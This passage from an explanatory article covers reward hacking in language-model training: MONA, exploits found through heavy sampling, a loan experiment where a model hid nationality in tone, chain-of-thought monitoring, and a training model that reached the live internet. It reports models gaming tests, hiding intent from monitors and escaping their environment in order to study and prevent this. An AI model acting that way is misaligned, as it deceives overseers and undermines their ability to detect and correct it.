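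MONA also can't stop an exploit that takes a single action. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the stored output. Developers would have to divide a task into actions small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard with very capable models. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most exploits.

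### Why more attempts make exploits worse

Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change the share of lucky answers, but it raises the chance of finding rare exploits. The four-premise argument for self-checking applies equally to an exploit that the model sometimes finds by chance.

Suppose an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand attempts have about a 10% chance of including it, but a run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, would include it about 530 times. If the exploit is the only success in a group of 16 attempts, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87. On problems where honest attempts nearly always fail, the exploit may be the only behaviour that training reinforces.

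Plentiful sampling helps outcome training only as far as the checker measures what the developer wants. A model can exploit little when the checker compares a number with a stored answer, but much more when the model writes the tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that when a reward departs from its designer's intentions, better exploration and optimization tend to make the problem worse.

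Planning further ahead can have the same effect. In a small simulated world, their agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could score twice by first blocking a camera with a box. The more future steps training took into account, the more likely the agent was to learn to block the camera.

### Approval compared with a PRM's score

A PRM scores a line of reasoning, while approval in MONA rates an action. Approval is closest to the change in value that Setlur and colleagues reward, since it estimates how much the action improves future prospects. But it must come from the overseer's prediction and can't depend on what happened after the action. This rules out the sampled continuations that Math-Shepherd uses for its labels.

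Farquhar and colleagues tested this restriction in a second environment. A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt, without mentioning either nationality.

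MONA prevented a hidden signal in the tone of the rewritten text when a language model rated that text. The signal returned when the rating came from letting a frozen model finish the task and recording the result, because the frozen model also responded to the tone.

VinePPO and the provers used by Setlur and colleagues also rely on continuations, so the loan experiment suggests that they wouldn't protect against a flawed outcome measure. Human step labels come closer to approval. Labelers for PRM800K were told to give the positive label only to steps that were correct and made progress towards the solution. Such labels would provide MONA's protection only if the developer credited each step with its own score, without adding the scores of later steps.

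### The case against rewarding written reasoning

Some safety researchers now object to scoring a model's reasoning at all. Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer or act, and when they plan to cheat, they often write the plan down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The text is useful evidence because the model has had little incentive to make it look good, and scoring the text gives the model that incentive.

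Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 40% of the time, and an exploit always passes the tests. A developer then subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit:

| Attempt | Average reward from tests alone | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exploit, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and can teach the model to hide its intent. When tests alone determine the reward, exploiting a flaw in them earns the same reward whether or not the model mentions the exploit in its reasoning, so a developer who reads the reasoning has a good chance of finding the exploit and repairing the tests. With the penalty, an exploit earns more reward if the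 model hides it.

The joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. Two of its endorsers, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* with Hunter Lightman and others. The two positions are compatible because Lightman and colleagues never trained a solver against their step scorer.

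The evidence that models learn to hide their plans comes from penalizing bad intentions. A PRM that marks algebra errors applies a different kind of pressure, so it may not lead to as much concealment. Still, solvers have repeatedly learned to write whatever their PRM scores highly, and a chain of thought written to score well is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. In the loan experiment, the model hid nationality in the tone of its reasoning when a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model did the same in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The pressure to use the information came from the reward for the final decision.

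### Reading reasoning without scoring it

OpenAI has made the separation part of its guidance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environments, so OpenAI objects to grading reasoning but not conduct.

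Other models can still read the reasoning during training, as long as their verdicts don't enter the reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such a system, which covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and alert people when something may need intervention. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This account comes from OpenAI and doesn't show how much reading the reasoning helped beyond monitoring the actions.

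Keeping a model's reasoning away from the reward is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure on this scale makes the models' readable reasoning harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

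### Which combinations each side can accept

The two sides disagree about less than their slogans suggest:

| Use of step-level judgement | Case for process supervision | Case against scoring private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward private reasoning | Accepts it, if the steps produce the answer | Rejects it |
| Read private reasoning without rewarding it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Reward or penalize actions | Accepts it | Accepts it |
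| Reward the steps of a submitted solution or proof | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Farquhar and colleagues take an intermediate position. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They advise against combining a monitor's penalty with rewards from the whole task unless the developer can tolerate encoded reasoning. They would accept the penalty if training credited each action only with its own reward.

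A submitted proof avoids the main difficulty because its steps are what the model was asked to produce. If every step is valid, the reader can rely on the proof, however the model found it. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* scores proofs this way. A developer who wants sound solutions to ordinary mathematics problems could likewise let the model reason privately and submit a worked solution, then use a PRM to score only that solution.

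However, the same network writes both the solution and the private reasoning, so training on the solution could still change the reasoning. A developer would have to keep testing the reasoning's monitorability, meaning whether it reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.
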